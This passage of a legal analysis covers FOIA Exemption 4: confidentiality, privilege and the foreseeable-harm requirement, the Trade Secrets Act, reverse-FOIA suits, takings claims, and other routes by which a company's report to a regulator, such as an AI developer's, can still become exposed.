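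Courts have also differed on whether the government obtains contract terms from a company when it negotiates them. In 2016 a New York court held that it had not, because the government had negotiated and agreed to the terms itself. A Washington court had earlier protected a negotiated royalty rate because the company had to supply the figure first. In the TVA case, Judge Larsen avoided the question by reasoning that any terms TVA had changed were too closely tied to the insurer's confidential risk assessment to release separately.

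### Privately held information

The submitter must "both customarily and actually" treat the information as private. It has to show how it usually handles such information and how it handled the particular information requested. Judges look at who inside the company can see the information, whether the company marks it as confidential, whether recipients sign confidentiality agreements, and whether it is already public.

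In *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense* (2019), the submitters had taken extensive precautions. They used confidentiality agreements, marked their documents, stored them on secure networks, and limited access to people who needed to know. Companies do not need to take all of these precautions. A California court found in 2022 that the lack of signed nondisclosure agreements did not defeat a claim of confidentiality, because everything else indicated that the company and the government had treated the information as confidential.

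Sharing information with a limited group does not necessarily make it public. In the TVA case, the law firm's updates went to a group with eight corporate members, and a second group had 16. Larsen considered both groups small enough, relying on sworn statements and the groups' confidentiality rules. She contrasted them with an earlier case in which information had gone to 265,000 families. But one group displayed its members' logos on its website, so TVA could not keep those names secret. The insurer had also published sample policies, but these did not reveal the pricing of TVA's own risks, so that pricing remained confidential.

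A company does not normally have to explain why it keeps something secret. The CREW case was an exception because of the argument the Bureau of Prisons made for withholding drug prices, quantities, lot numbers and delivery dates. The Bureau claimed that these details might reveal the suppliers' identities, which the suppliers kept private, rather than that the suppliers kept all the details themselves private. The D.C. Circuit therefore required the Bureau to show that the details could identify the suppliers. The Bureau later did so by explaining how someone could match delivery dates and lot numbers with public information, including a federal registration database.

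Proof of private treatment has become more demanding since 2019. In the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, officials wrote that an agency can often establish it from its own knowledge of the information or from the records themselves, and can use industry representatives when there are many submitters. Judges have often wanted more:

- In 2021 the Tenth Circuit rejected an affidavit from an agency's FOIA officer because its evidence of confidentiality was almost entirely hearsay.
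- The same year, a Washington trial court refused to rely on companies' objections because most were neither notarised nor made under penalty of perjury.
- In 2022 another judge in Washington held that an agency's impression of how an industry viewed its information was no substitute for evidence from the owners.

The Department of Justice now recommends an affidavit or other sworn document with specific facts about how the submitter treats the information. The submitter's evidence can also help establish the other elements. In *S. Env't L. Ctr. v. TVA* (2023), as summarised by the Department of Justice, declarations from two companies persuaded the judge that parts of their contracts were commercial because they covered rates, pricing and business strategy.

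Agency officials can still give useful evidence from their own work. In 2022 a judge accepted an affidavit from the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, because it drew on the Bank's long dealings with participants in its programs. According to the Department of Justice's *Gov't Accountability Project v. U.S. Dep't of Treasury* (2025), another judge found that most of a Treasury declaration was the kind of testimony courts routinely consider, but still denied judgment to both sides. A company that wants its report withheld would be unwise to rely on the agency to supply the evidence.

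### An assurance of privacy

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the government must also have promised to keep the information private. In 2019 the Department of Justice advised agencies to consider in every case whether such a promise was made, whether or not the law requires one. An agency can expressly promise confidentiality in a letter to the submitter, a notice on its website or a regulation.

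The Department took its test for when an assurance is implied from *Department of Justice v. Landano* (1993), a Supreme Court case about when the FBI's sources count as confidential. The test is based on the circumstances in which someone gave the government information. A long history of protecting similar records suggests an assurance, while a history of releasing them suggests there was none. The Department added that companies will often struggle to claim that what the government pays them is confidential, because those payments also reflect the government's own actions.

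Courts have not agreed on whether a government assurance of confidentiality is necessary. Several Washington trial judges have treated its absence as only one factor. Crowell & Moring's *Multiple Post-Argus Decisions Hold No “Assurance of Confidentiality” Required*, a law firm's note to clients, goes too far in concluding from two of these rulings that no such requirement currently exists. Other trial judges have assumed that an assurance is necessary and then found one, and one judge held in 2019 that if the law does require one, the parties opposing disclosure must supply at least some evidence that the government gave it. The D.C. Circuit declined to decide the question in 2023, in a case where CREW had not disputed the point. The Sixth Circuit also declined in 2026, in a case where TVA had signed confidentiality agreements with everyone concerned.

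An express promise avoids most of this uncertainty. In *Leopold v. DOJ* (2021), a bank gave sensitive information to a monitor who was checking its compliance with a settlement. The monitor's agreement stated that the reports "shall remain non-public", and the judge accepted this as an express assurance.

Several courts have accepted the Department of Justice's view that advance notice of publication defeats a claim of confidentiality. In 2020 a California court treated the Department of Labor's stated intention to post information online as decisive.

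Warnings that an agency *may* release information are more troublesome. In 2021 another California court found no assurance of privacy in a loan application that mentioned FOIA and the Privacy Act, which governs federal records about individuals. The court read these references as a warning that the government might disclose the information in some circumstances. But in 2022 a court in the same state held that a regulation that might permit disclosure did not outweigh the fact that the company and agency had treated the information as confidential in practice. Agencies commonly mention FOIA on their forms, so a submitter has good reason to ask for a specific written promise of confidentiality as well.

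The D.C. Circuit emphasised that Exemption 4 does not cover everything people tell the government in confidence. An agency's promise of secrecy can help make commercial information confidential, but it does not affect whether the information is commercial.

### Privileged information

Exemption 4 also covers "privileged" information. Courts have treated this as an alternative to "confidential", so an agency that cannot prove confidentiality might still be able to withhold a record as privileged. The information must also be commercial or financial and come from a person.

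Communications between lawyers and clients are the best-established example. In *Jordan v. Department of Labor* (2017), the judge upheld the withholding of a company email that was labeled privileged and expressly asked for legal advice. The judge refused to treat a second email as privileged, although it replied to the first and was copied to a lawyer. A company does not necessarily lose the privilege by giving a privileged document to an agency. In 1996 a Missouri court held that McDonnell Douglas had made only a "limited waiver" when it gave a federal agency its analyses of planned layoffs, which the company had prepared to obtain legal advice.

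Courts have been less willing to accept other privileges under Exemption 4. The Fifth Circuit declined to recognise a lender-borrower privilege, even though Congress had mentioned it when drafting FOIA. The Tenth Circuit held that a state court's order protecting documents from disclosure did not make them privileged.

The privilege for self-critical analysis would matter most to a company reporting its own failures. It rests on much the same argument about candour as the INPO case, applied to an organisation's review of its own mistakes. It has very little support in Exemption 4 cases. The Department of Justice cites one trial court that accepted it, in *Washington Post v. DOJ* (1987), and the D.C. Circuit reversed part of that decision the next year on other grounds. In 1993 a Kansas utility invoked the privilege to stop the NRC from releasing its documents. It lost because a state court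 had already rejected the same claim, so the federal judge did not have to decide whether Exemption 4 includes the privilege. A company would do better to show that a frank account of its failures is commercial and confidential than to rely on this privilege.

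## Must the government also show that disclosure would do harm?

A record can meet every element of Exemption 4 and still have to be released. Since 2016, FOIA has let an agency withhold an exempt record only if one of two conditions holds:

1. the agency "reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest protected by an exemption", or
2. "disclosure is prohibited by law".

This foreseeable harm requirement began as executive policy. Chin (2022), writing for the Second Circuit in *Seife v. FDA*, traced it to 2009, when President Obama told agencies to presume in favour of disclosure. Attorney General Holder then announced that the Department of Justice would defend a refusal only if one of the two conditions applied. Congress put nearly the same words into FOIA in 2016 because it thought agencies were using exemptions even when release would harm nobody. The Senate committee wanted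 agencies to identify a "specific identifiable harm".

The 2016 amendment at first seemed unlikely to matter much for Exemption 4. Castellano points out in *FOIA Exemption 4 After Argus Leader And The FOIA Improvement Act* that most courts already asked about competitive harm when deciding whether information was confidential. In 2019, *Argus Leader* removed competitive harm from the definition of "confidential", which left the amendment as the only part of FOIA under which a court might still ask about it.

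The Supreme Court did not say whether courts should do so. The amendment covers only requests made after 30 June 2016, and the newspaper had asked for the food-stamp figures earlier, so the justices interpreted "confidential" without mentioning the amendment. Lower courts have had to work out which interest Exemption 4 protects and what would harm it.

### Loss of privacy or loss of business

Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was one of the first to answer this question, in *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense* (2019). The League, a nonprofit that promotes small businesses, wanted about 2,000 pages on how Lockheed Martin and other defence contractors used small subcontractors. It argued that the 2016 amendment required proof of competitive harm. Alsup refused to use the amendment to get around a five-month-old Supreme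 Court decision. He held that Exemption 4 protects the private nature of information, which disclosure "would necessarily destroy".

On this reading, an agency that proves information is confidential has automatically proved that disclosing it would do harm. Alsup complained that after *Argus Leader*, companies seemed to need only the "magic words" about keeping information private for records to be withheld, and recalled that he had often seen them claim confidentiality for "standard fare blather". But he thought the Supreme Court had left him no choice.

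A Washington trial court disagreed the next month in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. CBP*, a dispute over emails from companies asking US Customs and Border Protection about bidding to build a border wall. According to the Department of Justice, the court required the agency to explain how release would harm a protected interest, "such as by causing 'genuine harm'" to the submitter's economic or business interests and thereby discouraging others from supplying similar information. The phrase "genuine harm" came from Justice Breyer's separate opinion in *Argus Leader*. The trial court acknowledged that the amendment partly replaced the competitive harm test that the Supreme Court had overruled.

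### The muscular dystrophy drug

In *Seife*, the Second Circuit was the first appeals court to choose between these readings. The case concerned Exondys 51, a drug that Sarepta Therapeutics developed for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that affects boys and young men. Sarepta tested the drug in two mid-stage studies of the same twelve patients. The FDA's reviewers unanimously recommended against approval because of deficiencies in the studies. The head of the agency's drug centre overrode them in 2016, and the FDA commissioner upheld her decision.

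Three months after the approval, Charles Seife, a science writer and journalism professor, asked for the records. The FDA eventually gave him about 45,000 pages but redacted parts of the reports on the two studies. By the time of the appeal, Seife no longer disputed that Exemption 4 covered the redacted passages. The main question was whether releasing them would do any harm.

The government and Sarepta urged the court to adopt Alsup's reading. Chin refused, mainly because that reading would leave the amendment with no effect on Exemption 4. Congress had aimed the amendment at information that was exempt but harmless to disclose, and no such information could exist under Exemption 4 if the loss of confidentiality were itself the harm. Chin also noted that Congress had expressly excluded Exemption 3 from the harm requirement, but not Exemption 4.

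He found the protected interest in the rest of the exemption's wording. Exemption 4 covers confidential information only if it is commercial or financial and comes from a person, so the harm must be to that person's commercial or financial interests. He saw no conflict with *Argus Leader*, in which the Supreme Court had interpreted only one word of the exemption.

Chin's reading is better. Alsup was right that judges cannot restore the 1974 test by redefining "confidential", but a court can apply the amendment without redefining the word, because the amendment is a separate rule that Congress enacted.

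Seife won this argument but lost the case because the court required very little evidence of harm. Sarepta relied on its chief of staff, Ian Estepan, who had long experience in healthcare investing but was not a scientist or doctor. He said competitors could use the redacted details to design studies of similar drugs, run trials comparing their own drugs with Sarepta's, and predict what Sarepta would measure in later research.

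One of Seife's witnesses, the former FDA official Peter Lurie, wrote that the study results had a "small incremental value to competitors". Chin treated this as an admission that release would cause some harm, and held that Seife had disputed only the amount. He reasoned that in an industry as competitive as pharmaceuticals, anything that helps a competitor necessarily hurts the company that did the work. He also rejected Seife's proposal to measure harm as a court would measure damages, by the fall in the information's economic value.

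Seife's other arguments also failed. He said that similar information was already public, but he did not specify which data had been public when he made his request. He also argued that release would serve public health. Chin called the dispute within the FDA "concerning" but replied that FOIA makes no exception for such cases. The harm requirement is therefore not a balancing test, and even a small commercial injury is enough to justify withholding a record that Exemption 4 covers, however strong the public interest in it.

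In *First Amendment Clinics Win Battle Over 2016 FOIA Amendments Meaning*, Seife's lawyers nevertheless called the ruling a significant victory for requesters. The ruling helps requesters when a company keeps information private out of habit or embarrassment and cannot explain what a competitor would do with it. It would probably not have helped the *Argus Leader*. The trial judge in that case had found *substantial* competitive harm speculative, but the Supreme Court thought publication would probably cost the grocers something, which is all that *Seife* requires.

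### Fear of less candid reports

A regulator may worry most that disclosure will make companies less frank. Under *Seife*, that harm does not count by itself, because it falls on the government and not on the submitter. For example, publishing an engineer's account of a mistake might make other engineers more guarded without losing the company any business. An agency in the Second Circuit would then have to release the account unless it could find some commercial injury or another ground for withholding it.

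The Washington formula is less clear. It mentions discouraging others from supplying information only as a result of harm to the submitter's business. But the words "such as" imply that other harms might qualify, and in *Naumes v. Department of the Army* (2022) one Washington judge counted harm to the government, accepting that releasing copyrighted material would hurt its owners financially and expose the Army to the cost of litigation.

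*Wilson v. FCC* (2022) came closest to directly testing whether disclosure would make companies less candid. The Department of Justice reports that the trial court called the FCC's "fear of reduced company candidness" reasonable and accepted, in general terms, its argument about competitive harm. The agency still failed to win judgment because its showing was too vague. Decades earlier, two D.C. Circuit panels had found much the same weakness in the NRC's evidence about the nuclear safety reports.

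Agencies have done better when they argued that disclosure would cause a specific economic injury as well as a loss of cooperation. In the 2021 case about a monitor's reports on a bank, the government explained that the reports described the bank's technology and its methods of detecting financial crime, which competitors could exploit. The court also accepted that release might discourage companies from cooperating with the government. In *Greenspan v. Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2022), another judge relied on economic harm and added that the submitter might volunteer less in future. These rulings suggest that a likely loss of cooperation can strengthen a case for withholding, but they do not establish that it is enough without economic harm.

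### Does the Trade Secrets Act make harm irrelevant?

Under the second condition in the 2016 amendment, an agency need not foresee any harm if another law prohibits disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, prohibits federal employees from disclosing a great deal of business information, so it could make the dispute about harm unnecessary.

Despite its name, the Act covers much more than trade secrets. It forbids disclosing, "to any extent not authorized by law", information about a company's "trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus". The same ban covers the identity of a person or business, its confidential statistics, how much it earns, loses and spends, and where its income comes from.

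In *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the Act's coverage is "at least co-extensive" with that of Exemption 4. The government can build a simple argument on that holding:

1. Any information that Exemption 4 covers is also covered by the Trade Secrets Act.
2. The Act forbids an agency to release such information unless some other law authorises the release.
3. Disclosure is therefore "prohibited by law", and the agency does not have to show harm.

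A requester might answer that FOIA itself now authorises the release, because since 2016 it has required agencies to release exempt records whose release would do no harm. But the two statutes depend on each other, because FOIA requires this only if no law prohibits disclosure, and the Trade Secrets Act prohibits disclosure only if no law authorises it. Another clause in the 2016 amendment probably favours the government. Under that clause, nothing in the amendment requires release of information "otherwise prohibited from disclosure by law", and the word "otherwise" suggests that a court should first ask what other laws forbid.

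The best objection to the government's argument is that if the Trade Secrets Act always satisfies the second condition, the harm requirement never affects an Exemption 4 case. Chin rejected that result when he interpreted the first condition. He did not need to rule on the second, because Sarepta had shown harm, but his reasoning about Exemption 3 would still apply. Congress would hardly have needed to single out that exemption if it had meant to excuse Exemption 4 as well. The objection isn't conclusive, however, because *CNA* was almost 30 years old when Congress passed the amendment, and legislators may have known that the second condition would cover much of what companies submit.

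Requesters can also answer that *Argus Leader* casts doubt on the first step. When the D.C. Circuit compared the Trade Secrets Act with Exemption 4 in 1987, the 1974 harm test still limited the exemption. The Supreme Court has since widened the exemption, but the wording of the Act has stayed the same. Some information that a company merely keeps private may therefore now fall within the exemption but outside the Act.

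Several courts have raised the possibility that Exemption 4 is now broader than the Trade Secrets Act, without resolving it. The Department of Justice cites a 1995 decision in which the D.C. Circuit noted that the two might no longer match, because the 1992 ruling on nuclear safety reports had widened Exemption 4 for volunteered information. In *Synopsys v. Department of Labor* (2022), the Ninth Circuit declined to decide the question. The Seventh Circuit had rejected the idea that the two cover the same information in 1984, before *CNA*. It wrote that Congress almost certainly designed the Act for a narrower group of secrets, whose disclosure "could be devastating to the owners and not just harmful".

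The Department says only that *Argus Leader* "may impact" the relationship, and that caution seems right. The Act's wording is very broad, and "operations" alone could describe much of what a company tells a regulator. "At least co-extensive" also allows for the Act to reach further than Exemption 4, so the Act might still cover everything in a wider exemption. Since 2019, though, an agency has good reason to explain how a particular record matches the Act's list rather than assume that it does.

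### Rulings since 2024

In recent rulings, judges have generally followed the Washington and Second Circuit approach and looked for commercial harm. They also do not seem to treat the Trade Secrets Act as an automatic substitute for proof of that harm.

In the execution-drug case, the Bureau of Prisons satisfied the requirement in March 2024. According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinion issued Mar 31 2024* (2024), the Bureau explained that companies identified as suppliers often face "harassment, threats, and negative publicity leading to commercial decline". The D.C. Circuit had held a year earlier that these consequences could not by themselves make the suppliers' names commercial. Once the trial judge found the names commercial for another reason, the same consequences were enough to show harm. Bad publicity can therefore justify withholding if the agency connects it to lost business, although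 the Senate committee warned in 2015 that fear of embarrassment would not be enough.

In *Government Accountability Project v. U.S. Department of Treasury* (2025), Judge Chutkan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that an agency relying on Exemption 4 "must also establish foreseeable harm from disclosure". The case concerned a company's licence to deal in Syrian oil. She did not decide whether releasing the information would do harm, because the Treasury had not yet proved that it was confidential.

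The August 2026 ruling on Tyson's climate-friendly beef went further, considering harm as a separate question even though the judge had already found that the withheld material consisted of trade secrets. By then Tyson had settled a related lawsuit and agreed that for five years it would not claim, without expert support, that its "Climate-Smart" beef programs would lower emissions. The judge held a hearing partly to find out whether the settlement had removed the harm. The government replied that Tyson could still use the work to develop a product and that competitors could exploit it in the meantime. According to LAW.co's summary, the court found competitive harm reasonably foreseeable. A company may therefore be able to show harm even after it has stopped making the claims for which it produced the information.

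Parties still dispute whether the government must also show harm. In a January 2026 brief, the Farm Labor Organizing Committee (2026) argued that the Department of Labor could not withhold the names of tobacco buyers because the names were not confidential and releasing them would not harm any protected interest.

Alsup's more protective reading is of limited use to a company deciding what to tell the government. As Castellano notes, FOIA allows any requester to sue in Washington, where most FOIA cases are filed, so a requester can usually avoid a California court that would presume harm. Castellano advised companies in 2022 to be ready to prove competitive harm much as they had under the 1974 test. Harm has since become easier to prove in the Second Circuit because of *Seife*, but a company still needs someone who can explain, for each kind of information, how the company would lose business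 if it were released.

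## What can still expose a report that Exemption 4 covers?

An agency can release a report that Exemption 4 covers, because the exemption allows withholding but does not require it. The exemption also applies only to FOIA requests, so it does not stop a congressional committee, a prosecutor, an opponent in a lawsuit or a hacker from getting the report another way.

### The agency's choice

The leading case began in May 1975, when the Defense Logistics Agency told the carmaker Chrysler that outsiders had requested two documents about its assembly plant in Newark, Delaware. They were the affirmative action program that Chrysler had to prepare as a government contractor and a government investigation report that Chrysler had never seen. Chrysler objected, but the agency decided to release both documents, and Chrysler sued on the planned release date. The trial judge found that Exemption 4 covered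 some of the material, namely lists of job titles and the number of people in each job. But Department of Labor rules provided for the release of such records, even exempt ones, if release served the public interest and no law prohibited it.

In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court held that FOIA gave Chrysler no right to stop the release. Justice Rehnquist wrote that FOIA lets judges order an agency to produce records, but not to keep them secret. FOIA by itself, he added, protects a submitter's interest in confidentiality "only to the extent that this interest is endorsed by the agency" that collected the information.

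Chrysler also relied on the Trade Secrets Act. The Court held that a company cannot sue under the Act, because it is a criminal statute and nothing suggested that Congress wanted companies to enforce it. But a company can use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge an agency's decision to disclose. That Act lets a court set aside a decision that is "not in accordance with law", which includes a decision to release information in violation of the Trade Secrets Act.

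Rehnquist rejected the government's argument that the Department of Labor's own rules supplied the legal authority the Act requires for a disclosure. A rule can authorise disclosure only if Congress gave the agency power to make rules of that kind and the agency followed the required procedure, including public notice and a chance to comment. The Department had not sought comments, and the statutes it relied on were not concerned with publishing business records. An agency's policy of openness is therefore not enough to authorise disclosure.

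Congress can lift the restriction, however, and has done so for some kinds of information. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board may disclose accident data even if the data include trade secrets, according to *When Algorithms Meet Regulators*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts. The firm warns that a future law on AI transparency might also authorise agencies to disclose AI developers' secrets.

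An agency can also reverse its decision to withhold records. According to the Department of Justice's *Heritage Found. v. DOJ* (2026), the government withheld records that former President Biden wanted kept private, then said it would give redacted copies to the requesters and the House Judiciary Committee. In June 2026 Judge Friedrich found that Biden was unlikely to prove this decision unlawful. The records were personal and the dispute involved the Privacy Act, so the ruling does not settle how a court would treat a company's report. But a company that relies on an agency to defend its secrets runs a similar risk whenever the agency's leaders or priorities change.

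### From marking to a lawsuit

A company can best protect a report before anyone requests it. In Executive Order 12600, the White House (1987) told agencies to let companies mark information as confidential when they submit it or within a reasonable time afterwards. Agencies may make these markings expire after a set period. Castellano recommends putting a notice on every page and attaching a letter saying that the company expects confidentiality. Neither step guarantees that Exemption 4 will apply, but both can help prove an assurance of privacy and remind FOIA staff to consult the company before releasing anything.

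If someone requests a marked record and the agency concludes that it may have to release the record, it must normally notify the submitter. The order makes exceptions, such as when the information is already public or a law other than FOIA requires its disclosure. A company may also get no notice if it had the chance to mark its information and did not, unless the agency has substantial reason to expect that disclosure would cause competitive harm.

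Notice is a weaker safeguard than it appears. FOIA does not require it, and Executive Order 12600 expressly creates no right that a company can enforce in court. Many agencies have written the procedure into their own regulations, but Congress did not add it to FOIA in its 2016 amendments. The order still defines confidential information by the "substantial competitive harm" test that the Supreme Court rejected in 2019. Barczewski notes that the Department of Justice has told agencies to consult submitters under the new definition, but Castellano found in 2022 that many were still sending out-of-date letters.

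The submitter then has a "reasonable period" to object, which is often short in practice. Castellano suggests sending the agency one copy with the sensitive passages highlighted and another with them redacted, along with a detailed explanation of why the law protects them. If the agency rejects the objection, it must send the submitter a written explanation a reasonable number of days before it releases the record. The submitter can use those days to go to court.

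Lawyers call the resulting case a reverse-FOIA suit, because the plaintiff wants the agency to withhold records. The company usually argues that release would violate the Trade Secrets Act and therefore be unlawful under the Administrative Procedure Act. That argument is less certain to work since *Argus Leader*, because Exemption 4 may now cover some information that the Trade Secrets Act does not. The company must also wait to sue until the agency has made a final decision to disclose.

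The rules in such a suit favour the agency. The submitter has the burden of proof, unlike a requester who sues. The judge generally asks only whether the agency considered the relevant factors and avoided a clear error of judgment, rather than deciding the matter afresh. According to the Department of Justice's guide to reverse-FOIA cases, an agency can win even if its prediction about the effects of disclosure is only as plausible as the submitter's.

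Judges also usually look only at the record the agency compiled before the suit. They have repeatedly refused to consider affidavits that companies first produced in court, although they have accepted agency affidavits that only summarised or explained the existing record. A company that sends the agency a brief, general objection and saves its evidence for the judge may therefore lose a case it could have won.

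Companies have won when an agency failed to address their evidence. In 1992 a Washington trial judge permanently barred NASA from releasing information about the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas, because NASA had not rebutted the company's evidence or gathered any of its own. In another case between them in 1995, a judge refused to let NASA repair an inadequate record. But a company lost in 1993 after the Securities and Exchange Commission had given it extra time and several chances to support its claim of confidentiality.

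Some judges defer less than these rules suggest. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit partly overturned a ruling that let the Air Force release McDonnell Douglas's contract information. Judge Garland dissented, objecting that the majority had replaced the agency's reasoning with an economic theory "of the court's own invention".

An injunction gives a company strong protection because the Supreme Court held in 1980 that an agency does not improperly withhold a record if a court order forbids its release. Another requester therefore cannot use FOIA to get around the order. Even an unsuccessful suit can delay publication. Chrysler got a temporary restraining order on the planned day of release in 1975, and four years later the Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether the agency could release the documents. But a reverse-FOIA suit cannot help once the record is public. Castellano therefore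 advises companies to focus on persuading the agency to withhold the record, and then to join the case on the agency's side if the requester sues.

### Compensation after disclosure

A company that cannot prevent a disclosure may be able to claim compensation for it. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million developing health, safety and environmental data, which it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. Congress changed the law in 1978 to let the EPA disclose much of this material and use it to evaluate competitors' applications. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires.

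In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property protected by the Fifth Amendment. Whether disclosing them would be a taking depended largely on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, and the law had changed twice.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law then provided | Could disclosure be a taking? |
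|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | It did not address disclosure of health and safety data. | No. Monsanto had no express promise of confidentiality. |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | It barred the EPA from disclosing data that Monsanto had marked as trade secrets, if the EPA agreed that they were. | Yes, if disclosure broke that promise and Monsanto did not receive adequate compensation. |
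| From 1 October 1978 | It openly allowed the EPA to disclose much of the data. | No. Monsanto knew the terms when it submitted the data. |

The Trade Secrets Act did not protect Monsanto's oldest data. Justice Blackmun wrote that the Act "is not a guarantee of confidentiality", because the government might later decide that disclosure served the public interest and authorise it. The Court also held that Monsanto could not stop the EPA from disclosing the data the company had submitted between 1972 and 1978, but could claim compensation afterwards.

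The decision probably requires a clearer promise of confidentiality than Exemption 4 does. An implied assurance may be enough for the exemption, but Monsanto needed an explicit guarantee, which a statute provided. An AI developer that relies on an agency's usual practice might therefore persuade a court that its report is exempt and still have no claim for compensation if the agency publishes it. Baker Botts advises AI companies to seek explicit assurances wherever they can.

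The Monsanto decision protects more than the trade-secret part of Exemption 4 in one respect. The parties used the Restatement of Torts' broad definition of a trade secret, which Judge Edwards had rejected for FOIA the year before. Safety data could therefore count as Monsanto's property, even though similar data about lenses were not trade secrets under the exemption. But that property was the competitive advantage Monsanto gained from secrecy. A developer whose report revealed an embarrassing failure, but nothing a rival could use, would probably lose no property of this kind.

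The Court also emphasised that Monsanto had chosen to submit data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. A developer that must report whether or not it wants a licence gets nothing comparable in return, so it would have a better argument than Monsanto that it never accepted the government's terms. *Monsanto* does not establish that this argument would succeed.

Vanda Pharmaceuticals later sought compensation for informal disclosures, alleging that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials had revealed its confidential information to competitors seeking approval for generic versions of its drugs. In January 2024 the U.S. Court of Federal Claims (2024) said it was a new question whether an official's disclosure, "intentional or inadvertent", could support a constitutional claim that the government had taken property. The court rejected Vanda's contract claim but let the constitutional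 claim continue.

Vanda lost that claim a year later, when the judge held that specifications for how fast the drugs dissolve were not Vanda's property (Lidgett, 2025, *Vanda Loses Takings Clause Arguments In Trade Secret Fight*). The FDA had rejected the rates that Vanda first proposed and suggested the ones it eventually approved, according to BioSpace's *Vanda loses confidentiality complaint over FDA's talks with generics developers*. So a company may have no claim over details that a regulator helped to write, even if they describe the company's own product.

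### Congress

Under section 552(d), FOIA "is not authority to withhold information from Congress". If a committee asks for a company's report, the agency cannot cite Exemption 4 to refuse, although it may have another legal ground, such as executive privilege. Committees can also use Congress's investigative power to demand information from the company itself.

Lawyers disagree about whether section 552(d) covers individual members of Congress. The Department of Justice applies it to each house, its committees and their chairs, and members whom a committee has authorised to ask. It treats other members much like ordinary requesters, although it said in 2019 that agencies should give their requests sympathetic consideration and often provide more than FOIA requires. But the D.C. Circuit held in *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979) that the provision covers any member who asks in an official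 capacity.

In *Murphy*, the court held that the Army did not waive a memorandum's exemption from public disclosure by sharing it with a member of Congress. That case concerned Exemption 5, which covers internal government documents, but its reasoning suggests that a committee can read a company's report without making it available to everyone else under FOIA.

Congress can still make the report public. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debates and committee hearings, so a company has little recourse if a member reads out its secrets there. The company can ask a committee to keep the report confidential, or to inspect it at the agency instead of taking a copy, but generally cannot force the committee to do either. An agency also cannot keep a report from Congress just by labelling it "controlled unclassified information", the government's term for sensitive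 material that is not classified. In a 2010 order, the White House stated that the label has no bearing on decisions about disclosure under other laws, including disclosure to Congress and the courts.

### Other agencies and the states

A report written for one regulator may be useful to others. FOIA does not govern sharing between federal agencies, and the Paperwork Reduction Act generally allows them to share the information they collect unless another law forbids it. Staff at the receiving agency then face the same penalties for unlawful disclosure as staff at the agency that collected the information. Some statutes expressly allow sharing. The 1978 pesticide law, for example, let the EPA reveal product formulas to any federal agency it consulted.

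A company can seldom block this kind of sharing unless a statute or an agreement restricts it. The company might get advance notice by asking for a written commitment when it submits the report. Without that commitment, it may not learn that a second agency has a copy until that agency asks a question or receives a FOIA request.

A report can also be exposed after a federal agency shares it with a state. Neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act binds state officials, so once a state agency holds the report, its confidentiality may depend on that state's public records law. The company might be able to object under the state's procedures or sue there, but a state court need not follow *Argus Leader* when it interprets state law. The federal agency can reduce this risk by requiring the state to agree to confidentiality before receiving the report, but the company should check that state law allows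 officials to keep that promise.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold a report from the public, but it does not limit how the government uses the report. An agency can use it to decide whom to inspect, to open an investigation or to support a fine, and can refer evidence of a crime to prosecutors. The Trade Secrets Act does not prevent these uses either. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the Act could not be read as assuring companies that an agency would not use their submissions internally. A corporation also cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination to avoid producing its records, because courts reserve that privilege for individuals.

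A company can contest charges that rely on its report, but it generally cannot stop the agency from using a lawful report unless a separate statute or agreement limits its use. If the government quotes the report in a court filing, the company can ask the judge to seal those passages. Judges often agree to seal valuable technical secrets, but they are less likely to seal evidence that is central to the case.

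Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can also get the report without FOIA, through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from the other. A plaintiff suing a developer can ask it for its copy of the report. The plaintiff may also subpoena the agency, which can raise its own objections. FOIA's exemptions are not privileges, so they don't block discovery in either case.

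A company may be able to delay production by arguing that a request is irrelevant, too burdensome or covered by a recognised privilege. Federal judges can also issue protective orders that restrict who sees trade secrets and confidential research, for example by allowing only the other side's lawyers and experts to read them. But these orders usually still let someone on the other side see the material, and it may become public if a party uses it at trial.

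AI developers already face this kind of litigation. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. According to the article, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replied, the article reports, that it has built protections for different age groups and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. The allegations concern a public product and what the company told its users, not a confidential report to the government.

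In suits like these, however, what the company knew and when can matter a great deal. The plaintiffs could demand emails, test results and other internal documents even if the company had never reported to the government. A candid report to the government would still be unusually useful to them, because it might gather scattered findings in one dated document that the company's managers had reviewed. Being confidential under Exemption 4 would not make the report less relevant.

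### Leaks and break-ins

A federal employee who leaks a report may violate the Trade Secrets Act, which is punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of the employee's job. But only the government can prosecute, and *Chrysler* bars the company from suing under the Act. If the company learns of a planned disclosure in time, it may be able to seek an injunction. After a leak, it can do little but seek redress, and the *Vanda* litigation suggests that compensation would be uncertain. The company may also be unable to identify the leaker.

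Hackers may get a report even if every official keeps it secret. In January 2024 an intruder broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system chemical plants had used to report their hazards and security measures to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The intruder got in through an Ivanti remote-access device, installed malicious software on it, and used that software several times over two days.

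That June, CISA told companies that the intruder might have accessed plants' security plans, assessments of their weaknesses, and personal information about people the plants had submitted for terrorism checks. It found no evidence that the intruder had copied any data and said the information was encrypted. But the filings included descriptions of how dangerous sites might be attacked, and Congress had given them special protection from public disclosure.

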